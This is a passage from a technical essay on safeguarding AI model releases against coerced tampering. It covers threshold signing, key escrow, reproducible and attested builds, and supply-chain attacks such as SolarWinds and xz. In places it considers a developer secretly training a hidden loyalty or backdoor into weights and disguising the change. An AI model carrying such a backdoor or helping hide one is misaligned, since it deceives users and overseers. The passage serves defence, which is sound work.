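Unlike in FROST, the root key exists in one piece, inside hardware that enforces the quorum. Using the key requires three officers as well as ICANN's staff, building and equipment. ICANN can relax the physical arrangement in an emergency. According to ICANN, officers could attend only remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic, so somebody on site presumably had to open the boxes for them.

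The root key needs only four signing ceremonies a year because it signs only another key, which then signs the everyday data. A developer could do the same for its TUF root keys, but would need a faster process for signing releases.

The DNS root key is also being replaced. ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025 and scheduled the switch for 11 October 2026. By July 2026, more than 95 percent of the resolvers (programs that look up names for users) that report their status had adopted it. Slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, show that the old key signs a set that includes the new one, much as in TUF. Resolvers then wait 30 days before they trust the new key automatically, which gives operators time to notice a key that nobody announced. TUF has no such waiting period. The example should add one, so that verifiers accept a new list of keys only 30 days after its publication.

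### Choosing t and n

A higher threshold makes forced releases harder, but it makes ordinary ones harder too. Suppose the developer can reach each holder with probability 0.9 when it needs a signature, and each holder yields to pressure with probability 0.1. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least three of five are available is:

```
10 × 0.9³ × 0.1²  +  5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1  +  0.9⁵  =  0.991
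```

The same formula with 0.9 and 0.1 exchanged gives the chance that at least three yield, which is 0.0086. Other thresholds compare as follows:

| Signatures required | Enough holders are reachable | Enough holders yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 4-of-7 | 99.7% | 0.27% |

Requiring three of five holders to sign is a reasonable compromise. Requiring four of seven is better on both measures, but the developer would have to find and pay two more holders. The probabilities are invented, and a real attacker would start with the holders most likely to give in.

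The assumption of independence matters more than the choice between these rows. If one order binds all five holders and has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of a forced release is 10%, the same as with a single key. The next table assumes that each country has a 10% chance of issuing an order that every holder there obeys. The last column shows the chance of a forced release once the developer's own country has issued such an order, which is the situation the control is meant for.

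| Where the five holders are | Orders bind at least three | The same, once the home country has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All in the developer's country | 10% | 100% |
| Three in the developer's country, two in a second | 10% | 100% |
| Two in the developer's country, two in a second, one in a third | 2.8% | 19% |
| Each in a different country | 0.86% | 5.2% |

Moving two of the five holders abroad therefore achieves nothing against the home government if the three at home can still sign.

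The same reasoning applies to employers, since a chief executive who can dismiss three of the holders can probably get three signatures. IAPS cites Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as evidence of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to, and giving keys to five employees would not have made either company safer. Outside holders can also be less independent than they look, for instance if an auditing firm earns most of its income from the developer or two holders have the same parent company. Governments that cooperate closely may act almost as a single holder.

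In the example, then, one holder should work for the developer and the other four for separate organisations in four other countries. Three outsiders could then approve a release that the developer never made, so the verifier should also require the developer's ordinary signature on every manifest. Samuel and colleagues describe this kind of combination, in which two roles with separate keys share one responsibility and an attacker has to compromise both.

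### Urgent fixes

The most practical objection is that collecting signatures can delay a release. If three of five key holders must sign, about one attempt in 117 fails to find enough holders, and even willing holders may be asleep or need a day to examine the release. Users may be exposed to a serious flaw in the meantime. IAPS concedes that many of its recommended measures reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

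Some emergencies can be handled without a signature, because the developer can take a hosted model offline and customers can stop using an installed one. The key holders can also sign a cautious fallback in advance, such as the current weights with stricter filters, which the developer can then activate at any time. They have to mark the fallback explicitly as acceptable, because TUF's verifiers normally reject older versions to prevent an attacker from reinstalling one with known faults.

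Fixes that nobody foresaw are harder to provide for. TUF lets the targets role delegate part of its authority, so two of the five holders could approve urgent changes to the prompt and filters, but not to the weights. Their approval could expire after three days unless a third holder signs. However, the probability that two holders yield is 8.1%, nearly ten times the figure for three, and a developer under pressure would call its altered prompt urgent. Three days is also long compared with the 16 hours that Grok's faulty instructions were live in July 2025. It would be better to start with fallbacks signed in advance and add an emergency rule only if those prove insufficient.

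### Holders who refuse

Requiring consent gives the holders a veto. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three can block every release. They might do so to demand more money, because they disagree with the developer's politics, or because their own governments ordered it. A holder who works for a competitor has an obvious motive to block releases. FROST can't identify a holder who doesn't respond, though the coordinator will notice that the response is missing.

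The developer will want a way to remove an obstructive holder, but the same procedure could remove a holder who refuses for a good reason. If the developer can replace holders on its own, it can keep replacing them until three agree. Removal should therefore go through the root keys, with four signatures and the 30-day wait. This is slow, and two holders who support each other can block it. The developer can reduce that risk by choosing holders with little to gain from obstruction and by agreeing fixed terms, so that most changes happen on schedule.

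### Contracts with outside signers

Outside holders need a contract, and its terms affect whether they can refuse to sign in practice. Their fee should be the same whether they sign or not. The contract should set a deadline for an answer, perhaps two working days, and require a written reason for a refusal. It should also allow a holder to refuse whenever they suspect that someone has pressured the developer. Without that clause, a developer acting on a government's orders could sue a holder who refuses for breach of contract, possibly in that government's courts.

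Confidentiality and liability are harder to settle. A developer will not want a competitor's employee to see an unreleased model, but a holder who sees only the manifest is approving a list of hashes. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they sign. However, checking more gives an injured user more reason to claim that the holder approved a dangerous product, and few organisations would accept that risk without an indemnity from the developer. The contract should define what a signature certifies, for instance that the holder rebuilt the serving code and obtained the same hash, and exclude any promise about how the model behaves.

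## Placing keys or weights in escrow

The outside signers in the example hold keys that they have agreed to use only under certain conditions, which is one form of escrow. People also use the word for a backup copy of a signing key or a stored copy of the weights. The three arrangements have very different effects on who can ship a model.

| What the developer deposits | What the developer can do alone | What the agent can do alone |
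|---|---|---|
| A complete signing key | Sign any release | Sign any release |
| A key share that every release needs | Block a release | Block a release |
| A copy of the weights | Sign any release | Compare a release with the copy, or leak the copy |

If a developer deposits a complete signing key with an escrow agent, the developer can still sign alone, and now the agent can too. Suppose again that each yields to pressure with probability 0.1, independently. An attacker who needs only one of them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%, nearly twice the 10% chance when only the developer holds the key. If both have to sign, the attacker's chance falls to 0.1² = 1%.

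A deposited copy of the weights gives the escrow agent evidence but doesn't affect who can sign. It restrains a developer only if the agent examines the copy and reports what it finds.

### The Clipper chip

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the best-known escrow scheme, which used the Clipper chip, a government-designed circuit for encrypting telephone calls. Each device would have two keys, and two independent bodies would store one each. To decode a call, officials would have to show both bodies legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order.

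Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that each call under the Escrowed Encryption Standard began with a copy of the call's key, encrypted so that the government could read it. The designers tried to make the chips unusable without this copy. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, reported a way around these safeguards in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The receiving chip tested the copy with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a sender could try random values until a meaningless one passed.

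The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw let two people hold a conversation that officials could not decode, but did not let outsiders listen in. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic objective of keeping calls secure while allowing lawful wiretaps.

Splitting the keys between two bodies did not help here, because users could avoid the escrow. A developer that supplies the verifier could bypass its outside signers in a similar way.

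### Which objections apply to signing keys

Blaze also wrote the main critique of such schemes with ten other cryptographers and security experts. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) examined government plans for access to encrypted data.

Some objections to key escrow apply only to keys that decrypt. If both parties to a call destroy its key afterwards, nobody can decode the call later, but escrow requires an agent to keep the means to decode it for years. Governments also wanted agents to respond to requests within two hours, day and night, without telling the key's owner. A stolen signing key doesn't expose old conversations, and an outside signer can take two days to respond and need not hide the request from the developer.

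Most of the other objections also apply here. An escrow agent's staff may abuse their access out of greed, ideology or fear of blackmail, and a store of valuable keys attracts thieves. The agent has to tell genuine requests from forged ones. It may also relax its security, go bankrupt or come under a competitor's control. Abelson and colleagues suggest that the risks may be even greater for authentication keys, which include signing keys.

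They also object to escrowing signing keys in particular, because if two parties hold the same key, nobody can prove which of them used it. If an altered model shipped, the developer and the escrow agent could each blame the other. Escrow isn't needed as a backup either, since the owner of a lost signing key can revoke it and get a new one. They conclude that "there are simply no legitimate uses for authentication or signature key recovery".

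That seems right for the developer's release key, which the root holders can replace. It is less clear for the root keys, because if two of the five were permanently lost, no one could change the list of keys. Each root holder could reasonably keep a spare copy of their key in a second safe of their own, which protects against a fire without giving anyone else the key.

Governments renewed their demands for access two decades later, and many of the same people responded. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) recall that officials had abandoned the earlier attempts while innovation on the internet flourished. They warn that the new requirements would probably introduce flaws that are hard to detect, and that a worldwide access system would be difficult to govern in a way that respects human rights and the rule of law. Signing raises the same governance problem,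 since any government that can command an agent gains whatever power the agent's key confers.

### What a deposited copy adds to a hash

A signed manifest is enough to show that a file has changed, but an escrow agent with copies of both versions can also check the developer's description of the change. If the developer describes release 4 as a lightly retrained release 3, the agent can measure how far each weight has moved and put the same questions to both models. This may expose a false description, but the agent cannot determine the purpose of a change from the differences in the weights, and a backdoor may need only small changes.

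The comparison requires access to the new weights, which developers guard closely. A trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined suggests a way to provide that access. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), OpenMined placed Anthropic's model and the institute's confidential biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents other software cannot read. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved. Once the model and questions were in place, the evaluation took less than two hours. A developer and an escrow agent could use the same method to compare two releases, though the trial did not test this.

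A deposit is useful for comparison only if the agent keeps old versions. Codekeeper, which sells escrow services, says in *What is AI escrow?* that it offers automatic daily copying so that the deposit always reflects the system in use. That suits a customer who wants to keep running the system after the supplier fails. But if each copy overwrote the last, an altered model would replace the original in the deposit within a day. In the example, the agent may therefore add copies but not delete them.

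The escrow agent also has to be someone other than the likely source of pressure. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced that September by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Secretary of Energy their weights on request. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The copies would be used for testing, and the bill does not provide for comparing them with later releases. A government with the weights could also alter them, though it would still need the signing keys to pass the result off as the developer's.

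A more recent US review arrangement has a similar gap. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review during which models would sit in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. These limits might prevent tampering during the review. To detect tampering afterwards, reviewers would have to record the model's hashes and compare them with those of the version the developer ships.

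### Proposals to share control of the weights

Several proposals would encrypt the weights and let outsiders decide when anyone may decrypt them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most detailed on this point. It describes a hypothetical project in which nine founding countries jointly develop AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, if that proved technically feasible. Decryption would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four could block it.

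Forethought proposes using escrow to stop the United States from taking over a multinational AI project in which it would have 52% of the votes and half the computing power. The plan, which Forethought describes as tentative, would also give every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. However, the encrypted weights must be decrypted before they can run, and whoever controls the data centre where this happens may be able to copy them.

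*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes "model locking", which would make weights unusable outside authorised environments unless an oversight body granted a key. That body could refuse a developer the key, but it would also become an obvious target for pressure.

Part of the technology needed for escrow exists. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a working prototype of a file format for encrypted weights, with the keys held in a separate service. Its threat model assumes that the key service is trustworthy and does not cover how to protect it. The format therefore does not restrain a developer that runs the key service.

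*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which many participants train and run a model together and none can extract the complete weights. The aim is to let them charge for access and share the revenue. It works only if no participant or colluding group has more than a small part of the computing power required, which rules out a developer with its own data centres.

Encrypting a model's weights after training does not by itself stop the developer from modifying them, because the developer already has an unencrypted copy. Escrowing the decryption key would bind the developer only if customers' machines refused to run anything the escrow agents had not approved, and requiring the agents' signatures is a simpler way to ensure that.

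None of these proposals describes a leading developer that needs an outside agent's key share to release a model, and Codekeeper does not name any developer whose weights it holds. There seems to be no public example in production, though private contracts may exist.

### An agreement for the example

The agreement for the 140 GB model keeps the ability to sign separate from the ability to open the deposit.

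| Item | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| The developer's release key, which every manifest needs | The developer, with no copy elsewhere |
| Five further release keys, of which three must sign | One employee and four outside organisations |
| An encrypted copy of every release | An escrow agent in a sixth country, and a second agent elsewhere |
| The key that decrypts those copies | The same five holders, one share each, any three of which are enough |

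The developer deposits each release before it reaches customers. The developer could deposit one set of files and ship another, so the escrow agent needs to check the contents. In Codekeeper's most thorough service, engineers try to rebuild and run the system from the deposit in an isolated environment. In the example, engineers run this test on every new set of weights. Three holders supply their key shares, and the engineers compare the decrypted files with the signed manifest before running the model.

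Codekeeper lists the usual triggers for release, such as insolvency, and suggests negotiating others, including steep price rises and the withdrawal of a model version. In the example, release is triggered only if the developer goes out of business or fails to repair a serious fault within 60 days of written notice. A sale of the company isn't a trigger, because a new owner still needs three of the five holders to sign.

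When a customer requests release and claims that the developer is insolvent, the agent looks up the case in the court's own register, without relying on documents from the customer, and contacts two people at the developer whom the contract names. The developer then has ten working days to object. The agent does not treat silence as consent, because the developer may have been forbidden to speak. Each holder checks the evidence separately before giving up a share. This process is slow, but the two-hour deadlines that Abelson and colleagues criticised would leave little time to detect a forged request.

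If the developer fails, customers who installed the model already have its weights. Those who used the hosted service need machines that can run the model and the deposited copy, which they may use but do not own. Both groups will eventually need updates, which nobody can release without the developer's key. The root holders can replace that key with a new maintainer's key, which takes four signatures and the usual 30-day wait.

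The four outside holders could also do this while the developer is still in business. The contract forbids it, and the 30-day wait gives the developer time to warn its customers, but neither makes it technically impossible. The developer has to accept some risk of this kind if it wants its customers to receive updates after it closes.

Laws differ in what a government can demand from an escrow agent or key holder, but the escrow agreement can limit what any one order achieves. If the storage agent is ordered to hand over the files, the government gets only encrypted copies, which are useless without three shares. If the agent is ordered to destroy the files, the second agent still has copies, and if it is ordered to replace them with altered ones, the signed manifest will expose the change. An order to one of the five holders yields one signature and one share. If the storage agent goes bankrupt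 or changes owners, the developer moves the deposit elsewhere, although the old agent may secretly keep a copy.

### Renewing shares after a leak

Suppose a thief copies one share of the key that decrypts the deposit. The holders can make the stolen share useless without changing the key, using a method called proactive secret sharing. In the earlier toy example, the secret was 7 and the three holders had the shares 10, 2 and 5, with all arithmetic modulo 11. To renew the shares, each holder picks a random slope, say 1, 5 and 9, and sends every other holder that slope multiplied by the recipient's position. The slopes add up to 15, which counts as 4, so the shares change like this:

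```
holder 1:    10 + 4 × 1 = 14, which counts as 3
holder 2:     2 + 4 × 2 = 10
holder 3:     5 + 4 × 3 = 17, which counts as 6
```

The secret is still 7. Holders 1 and 2 now have shares of 3 and 10, so the line has a slope of 7, and one step back from 3 gives −4, which counts as 7. A thief who has holder 1's old share, 10, and later steals holder 2's new share, also 10, would get a flat line and wrongly conclude that the secret was 10.

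Renewal works only if the thief has fewer shares than the threshold and the holders delete their old shares. The affected holder also needs a clean machine, or the thief can read the renewal messages and update the stolen share. Holders may not notice a theft, so they should renew on a schedule, perhaps every three months. If three shares leak, the holders need a new key and the agents have to encrypt the deposit again, but this won't protect the weights from someone who has already copied the old encrypted files.

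The release keys need a different remedy, because each holder has a complete key. A holder whose key leaks generates a new one, and the root holders add it to the list. During the 30-day wait, a thief with the old key would need only two more of the five holders' signatures, plus the developer's. Verifiers should therefore suspend a leaked key as soon as four root holders sign the suspension, and apply the wait only to its replacement. The threshold stays at three, so a suspension cannot make a forced release easier. It does make ordinary releases harder, because the chance of reaching three willing holders falls from 99.1% with five holders to 94.8% with four.

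## Rebuilding the software from its source

An outside signer in the example needs more than a manifest to judge a release. The developer can show the signer the serving software's source code, the text its programmers wrote. But servers mostly run compiled programs, in which the source has been translated into processor instructions that even experts need a very long time to understand. A developer under orders could show its signers harmless source code, compile something else and put the hash of the resulting program in the manifest.

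The signers can close this gap by compiling the source themselves and comparing hashes, if the build is reproducible. By the usual definition, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the released files bit for bit (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*).

A match shows which source the program came from, but the signers still have to judge that source. Educated Guesswork estimates that reading Firefox at one line per second would take about a year. A dishonest developer could also disguise its change as an ordinary mistake, or leave a known flaw unfixed.

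### Why two builds of the same source differ

Compiling the same source twice often gives two different files, even if nobody has tampered with anything. Levsen lists timestamps and build paths as the most common reasons.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into the program | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source |
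| File order | Disks list the same files in different orders, and the build joins them in that order | Sort the files by name first |
| Paths | The program records the folder in which someone built it | Build in a folder with an agreed name, or remove the path |
| Compiler and library versions | A newer compiler translates the same line differently | Fix the exact version of every tool and check its hash |
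| Time zone and language | Dates and sorting follow the local settings | Use the same settings for every build |
| Measurements during the build | The build runs the program, measures it and optimises accordingly | Save the measurements and reuse them |

Firefox uses measurements of this kind. According to Educated Guesswork, its builds are not reproducible, but those of the Tor Browser, which is based on Firefox, are. Smaller causes can be hard to find. When Mozilla's engineers changed only the formatting of the source code for Firefox's security library, the compiled file also changed, because a few places in the code inserted their own line number into a piece of text.

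Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the method, maintains tools for finding why builds differ. One locates the differences between two files. Another deliberately makes a disk behave unpredictably, so that a build's hidden dependence on things like file order shows up before release.

Many build tools read the fixed date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. But a builder of Bitcoin Core who already has this setting on their machine can get different hashes from everyone else, as willcl-ark (2025) points out in *guix*. The proposed solution was a warning in the build script.

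### How Bitcoin Core does it

Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running a node of the bitcoin network, relies on independent builders for each release:

1. The maintainers mark one version of the public source as the release.
2. Volunteers compile it on their own machines with Guix, a package manager that gives them all the same compiler, tools and libraries.
3. Each volunteer hashes the resulting programs, signs the list of hashes and publishes it in a shared repository.
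4. The maintainers generate the signatures that Windows and macOS expect and pass them to the builders, who attach them and sign a second list of hashes.
5. Users pick builders they trust and check that enough of them have signed the hashes of the files on offer.

The fourth step is separate because the volunteers don't have the maintainers' signing keys, so they could never reproduce a file that already contained a signature.

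Anyone may take part, and some regular builders write no code for the project. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue* puts the number of independent builders at "dozens" but gives no count for any particular version. Bitcoin Core keeps a folder for each signer of each release, so the exact number is public. Kaburu's *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide* gives instructions for newcomers, based on building version 31.0 on Fedora Linux.

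Independent building need not take long. On 26 October 2026 the maintainers dropped version 32.0 because of last-minute problems, although they had already marked its source, and announced a corrected version 32.1. The finished programs were available two days later (fanquake, 2026, *Release Schedule for 32.1*). The contract in the example gives an outside holder about the same time to answer.

One honest builder is enough to expose a false release, if others pay attention. But under the example's 3-of-5 rule, the verifier would accept a release signed by three holders even if a fourth got a different hash. The holders should therefore agree that any mismatch stops the release until someone has explained it. A holder could falsely report a mismatch to delay a release, but not for long, because the others can repeat the build to check the claim.

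The number of signatures also means little unless the verifier knows whose they are, since one person can generate a hundred keys. Bitcoin Core's checking script counts all good signatures towards its minimum and reports separately which of them the user trusts. A contributor took this for a bug in 2026. The discussion in Bitcoin Core's *verifybinaries* (2026) suggests that the behaviour is deliberate, though a maintainer noted that the script had confused people at least twice in two months. The verifier in the example avoids the problem by counting only signatures from keys in the root file.

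### How much of Debian can be rebuilt

Bitcoin Core is a single program. Debian, a version of Linux that many servers run, is a better guide to whether reproducible builds work on a large scale. Its project rebuilds every package from source and compares the result with the one users download. Levsen gave these figures in May 2026:

| Part of Debian | Packages for ordinary PC processors | Packages that suit any processor |
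|---|---|---|
| forky, the next version | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| trixie, the current stable version | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |

A separate test is harder to pass because it deliberately varies the build environment. In that test, Reproducible Builds counts 95.4% of forky's packages for PC processors as reproducible. The table is more relevant to the example, because a signer can copy the developer's environment exactly and wants to know whether the shipped file matches.

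The low figures for security updates come from few packages, with only 15 failures in one column and 17 in the other. They are still a concern for the example, because the signers will have to check urgent fixes too.

Even when most packages can be reproduced, an attacker can target the rest. On Levsen's example system, 60 of 2,268 installed packages could not be reproduced, and rebuilding would not detect a change to any of those 60. Debian is now trying to eliminate such packages. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages", and Debian's software began to keep new packages out of the next version if they cannot be reproduced. It also blocks packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Packages that were already unreproducible may stay for now, and Debian (2026) lets maintainers apply for exceptions.

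Someone also has to do the rebuilding. Levsen counts five or six servers that do this for Debian, and asks for more so that users don't have to rely on his own. Debian has also packaged an installer add-on, which Debian (2026) describes as "threshold-based". With such a tool, a customer's machine can require several matching rebuilds before it installs anything.

Software gets harder to rebuild over time. A study of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, covered 18,904 app versions that had been reproducible at publication. Reproducible Builds reports that 83% still compiled when rebuilt later and that 94% of those came out identical, or about 78% overall. Most failures came from missing dependencies, the other software that a build needs. The signers in the example should therefore rebuild before release, and the escrow deposit should include the compiler and every library alongside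 the weights.

### A compiler that inserts hidden code

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, challenged that assumption in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* by describing a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserts a backdoor when the compiler is given the program that checks passwords. The second inserts both additions into the new compiler when the compiler is given its own source.

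The attacker can then delete the additions from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the password program will find nothing wrong, but compiling the compiler's source with the corrupted compiler produces another corrupted compiler.

Reproducible builds don't fully protect against this attack, although Bitcoin Magazine calls them the antidote to it. Guix gives every builder the same compiler, so if that compiler were corrupt, dozens of people would produce the same corrupt program and all their hashes would match.

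David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, worked out a better answer, called diverse double-compiling, and proved in his 2009 doctoral dissertation that it works under stated assumptions. It uses a second, unrelated compiler. Suppose someone suspects their copy of GCC, a common compiler that can compile itself:

```
unrelated compiler  +  GCC's source  →  first result
first result        +  GCC's source  →  second result
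compare the second result with the suspected copy of GCC
```

The first result will not match the suspected copy, because two compilers choose different instructions for the same source. But it should behave exactly as an honest GCC would. If it then compiles GCC's source, it should produce the same bits as an honest GCC compiling itself. A second result identical to the suspected copy therefore shows that the copy contains nothing beyond what its source describes. A difference means that the copy contains something else or that one of these assumptions is wrong:

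- The unrelated compiler has no hidden code that affects GCC. It may have other faults, so the attacker would have to have corrupted both compilers in compatible ways.
- GCC's source means the same to both compilers and doesn't rely on the quirks of one.
- GCC's build is reproducible.
- The tester has the right source and knows how the suspected copy came about.
- The computer and the tools that run the test are honest.

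Wheeler tried the method on a small C compiler, two small Lisp compilers and GCC. One of the Lisp compilers was deliberately corrupt, and the method detected the corruption.

Builders can also get some of the benefit with less work. b10c.me's *Matching Hashes* describes rebuilding the main program of Bitcoin Core 31.0 with Nix, another package manager. The result exactly matched the official version, which was built with Guix. Tampering only with the tools that Guix supplies would probably have caused a mismatch. But both builds used GCC, so the match does little to rule out a flaw that both copies of GCC had inherited.

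### SolarWinds and xz

The SolarWinds attack is the clearest case for rebuilding. The intruders placed a program on the company's build server that swapped in an altered source file while the server compiled Orion, a network management product, and then restored the original. They did not change the company's stored source. SolarWinds sent out the first infected updates in March 2020, and as many as 18,000 customers installed one before the security company FireEye exposed the attack in December.

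Engineers reviewing the stored source would have found nothing wrong. If they had compiled it on a clean, separate machine, they would have got a different file from the one SolarWinds shipped. But unless the build was reproducible, they could easily have put the difference down to timestamps instead of treating it as a warning.

Nobody outside SolarWinds could have run this test, because the source code was secret. The company later began to build its software in several separate environments and compare the results. This helps defend against another intruder but not against the head of the company, so in the example at least some of the rebuilding has to happen outside the company.

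The xz attack came from inside the project that develops XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024 this person published two releases containing a backdoor that could give its owner control of some servers. The backdoor's code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the step that activated it was only in the release archive, the packed copy of the source that Linux distributors download. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than usual.

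A rebuild from the release archive would have matched exactly, because the official builders had used the same archive. Building from the repository would have produced a program without the active backdoor, and the mismatch could have led someone to the extra step. Comparing the two sets of source files directly would have been quicker.

Harmless differences between archives and repositories are common, because maintainers often add generated files when they pack a release. *VCAligner*, one of the papers that Reproducible Builds summarises, examined 2,984 popular Python packages. The usual method of finding the matching source by its version label failed for 15% of them. Searching by content instead cut the number of changes left for people to inspect from over 10.3 million to under 65,000. According to Reproducible Builds, Debian now has a service called Debaudit that checks the source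 package itself before anyone rebuilds from it.

The signers in the example can avoid archives and build from an exact version in the repository, as Bitcoin Core's builders do. That would have defeated the xz attack in the form it took. However, Jia Tan could have put the activating step in the repository too, although someone would have been more likely to notice it there. Every rebuild would then have matched, and only a careful reviewer could have caught the attack.

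### The software that serves a model

The program that serves a model is made of parts from different suppliers. On NVIDIA hardware, outsiders can rebuild only some of them.

| Part | Who can see the source | What a signer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's serving code | The developer, and anyone it chooses to show | Rebuild it, if the developer provides the source |
| Python packages and PyTorch, a framework for running models | Everyone | Rebuild them |
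| NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN, which do much of the arithmetic | NVIDIA | Check that the files are the ones NVIDIA published |
| The GPU driver | Everyone for the part inside the operating system's kernel, NVIDIA for most of the rest | Rebuild the open part and check the hashes of the rest |
| Firmware, the software inside the GPU | NVIDIA | Check the version |

Even the open parts take work to rebuild exactly. *No Snake Oil*, by Dietrich and colleagues, another paper in the July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds, studied 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. Only 15.4% of one automatic tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of another's matched the published files bit for bit. The paper's own tool, which ignores differences that its rules treat as harmless, counted 60.2% and 78.9% of their rebuilds from equivalent source as equivalent. Google's OSS Rebuild similarly evens out some differences,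 such as those in archive compression, before comparing files (Reproducible Builds, 2025).

In the example, signers can avoid much of this uncertainty if the developer compiles every open package itself, from fixed source and with fixed tools, and ships those copies. The signers then have to match the developer's build rather than the published files, and can insist on identical bits. An attacker would have less room to disguise a change as one of the differences that a comparison tool ignores.

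The closed libraries are a harder problem. Signers can treat them as fixed inputs, record their hashes and compare these with the hashes of other NVIDIA customers' copies. A pressured developer then cannot alter the libraries unnoticed, but NVIDIA could, and it may answer to the same government. AMD publishes the source of most of its equivalent libraries, so a developer using AMD's chips could offer its signers a more complete rebuild, though the firmware would still be closed.

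Some GPU code comes in an intermediate language, which the driver translates for the particular chip only when the program starts. PyTorch can also generate new GPU code while it runs. In both cases, the instructions that process the customer's question do not appear in any manifest. The developer can instead translate the code in advance for each type of chip, list the results in the manifest and switch off translation at run time. Signers can repeat that translation and compare hashes, but NVIDIA's translator is closed-source, so they cannot check it with diverse double-compiling, which requires the compiler's source.

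The weights have no source code in this sense, and checking them by repeating the training run is a different and much more expensive task.

### Attested builds

A developer may refuse to show its serving code to four outside organisations, especially if one of them works with competitors. An attested build lets them check where a program came from without seeing its source. It uses a secure enclave, the kind of protected hardware in which OpenMined ran its trial with Anthropic's model:

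1. The enclave loads a build environment that the signers have inspected and whose hash they know.
2. The developer sends in its source in encrypted form.
3. The build environment decrypts and compiles the source inside the enclave, and hashes both the source and the finished program.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the hashes of the build environment, the source and the program.

The signers compare the last of these hashes with the manifest. If SolarWinds had used such a system, the statement would have recorded the hash of the altered source, and comparing it with the hash of the stored source would have revealed the change. The method is fairly new in practice. The Reproducible Builds report for May 2026 included Kettle, a system for attested builds.

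An attested build gives weaker assurance than a rebuild, because the signers cannot repeat it without the source. They have to trust the chip's maker, and anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can forge a statement. The hash also shows very little about what the program does if nobody outside the developer has read the source. A pressured developer could feed the enclave altered source and get a truthful statement about it. At least one person the signers trust therefore has to read the source, perhaps on the developer's premises, and confirm its hash.

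The method also can't verify NVIDIA's libraries, because the developer doesn't have their source code to submit. NVIDIA would have to run the attested build itself.

In the example, the enclave should be in an outside holder's building, because physical access makes the chip easier to attack. It would be better still if two holders each ran the build on chips from different makers and compared the results, because an attacker would then have to break both chips. The holders could compare the two programs by hash only if the developer had made its build reproducible.

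## Checking that the weights came from the declared training

A developer produces weights by training, so there is no source code to rebuild them from. The weights start as random numbers. The training program runs a batch of text through the model and computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each weight would change the model's error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. The nearest equivalent of source code is the complete set of inputs to the run: the data and their order, the training program, its settings and the starting numbers.

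A pressured developer could train a secret loyalty into the weights and describe the training run as ordinary. Outsiders who have the inputs can check the description by repeating the run, much as they would check a program by rebuilding it from source. But even when the description is accurate, the repeated run usually doesn't produce bit-for-bit identical weights, and repeating it for a large model costs millions of dollars.

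### Why an honest repeat gives different weights

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In ordinary double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

Training uses lower precision, so the rounding errors are larger. A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of small processors and adds up their partial results. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the software version, and sometimes on which processor finishes first. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so small rounding differences spread to every weight.

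Random choices also make runs differ. The training program uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer can make these choices repeatable by recording the seed, the number from which the program derives all its random numbers, but the seed does not fix the order of the additions.

A verifier that compares hashes of the weights will reject most honest repeats of the training run, but one that tolerates small differences gives a dishonest developer some room to hide a change.

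### What a full repeat costs

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, the pieces of text that the tokenizer produces. Two are for running the text through the model and four for computing the gradient. If the developer in the example trained on 15 trillion tokens, a full repeat takes:

```
70 × 10⁹ weights  ×  15 × 10¹² tokens  ×  6  =  6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
```

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 an hour, repeating the training run would take 4.4 million chip-hours, or 18 days on 10,000 chips. It would cost almost $9 million, which few outside signers could afford.

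### Checking a random sample

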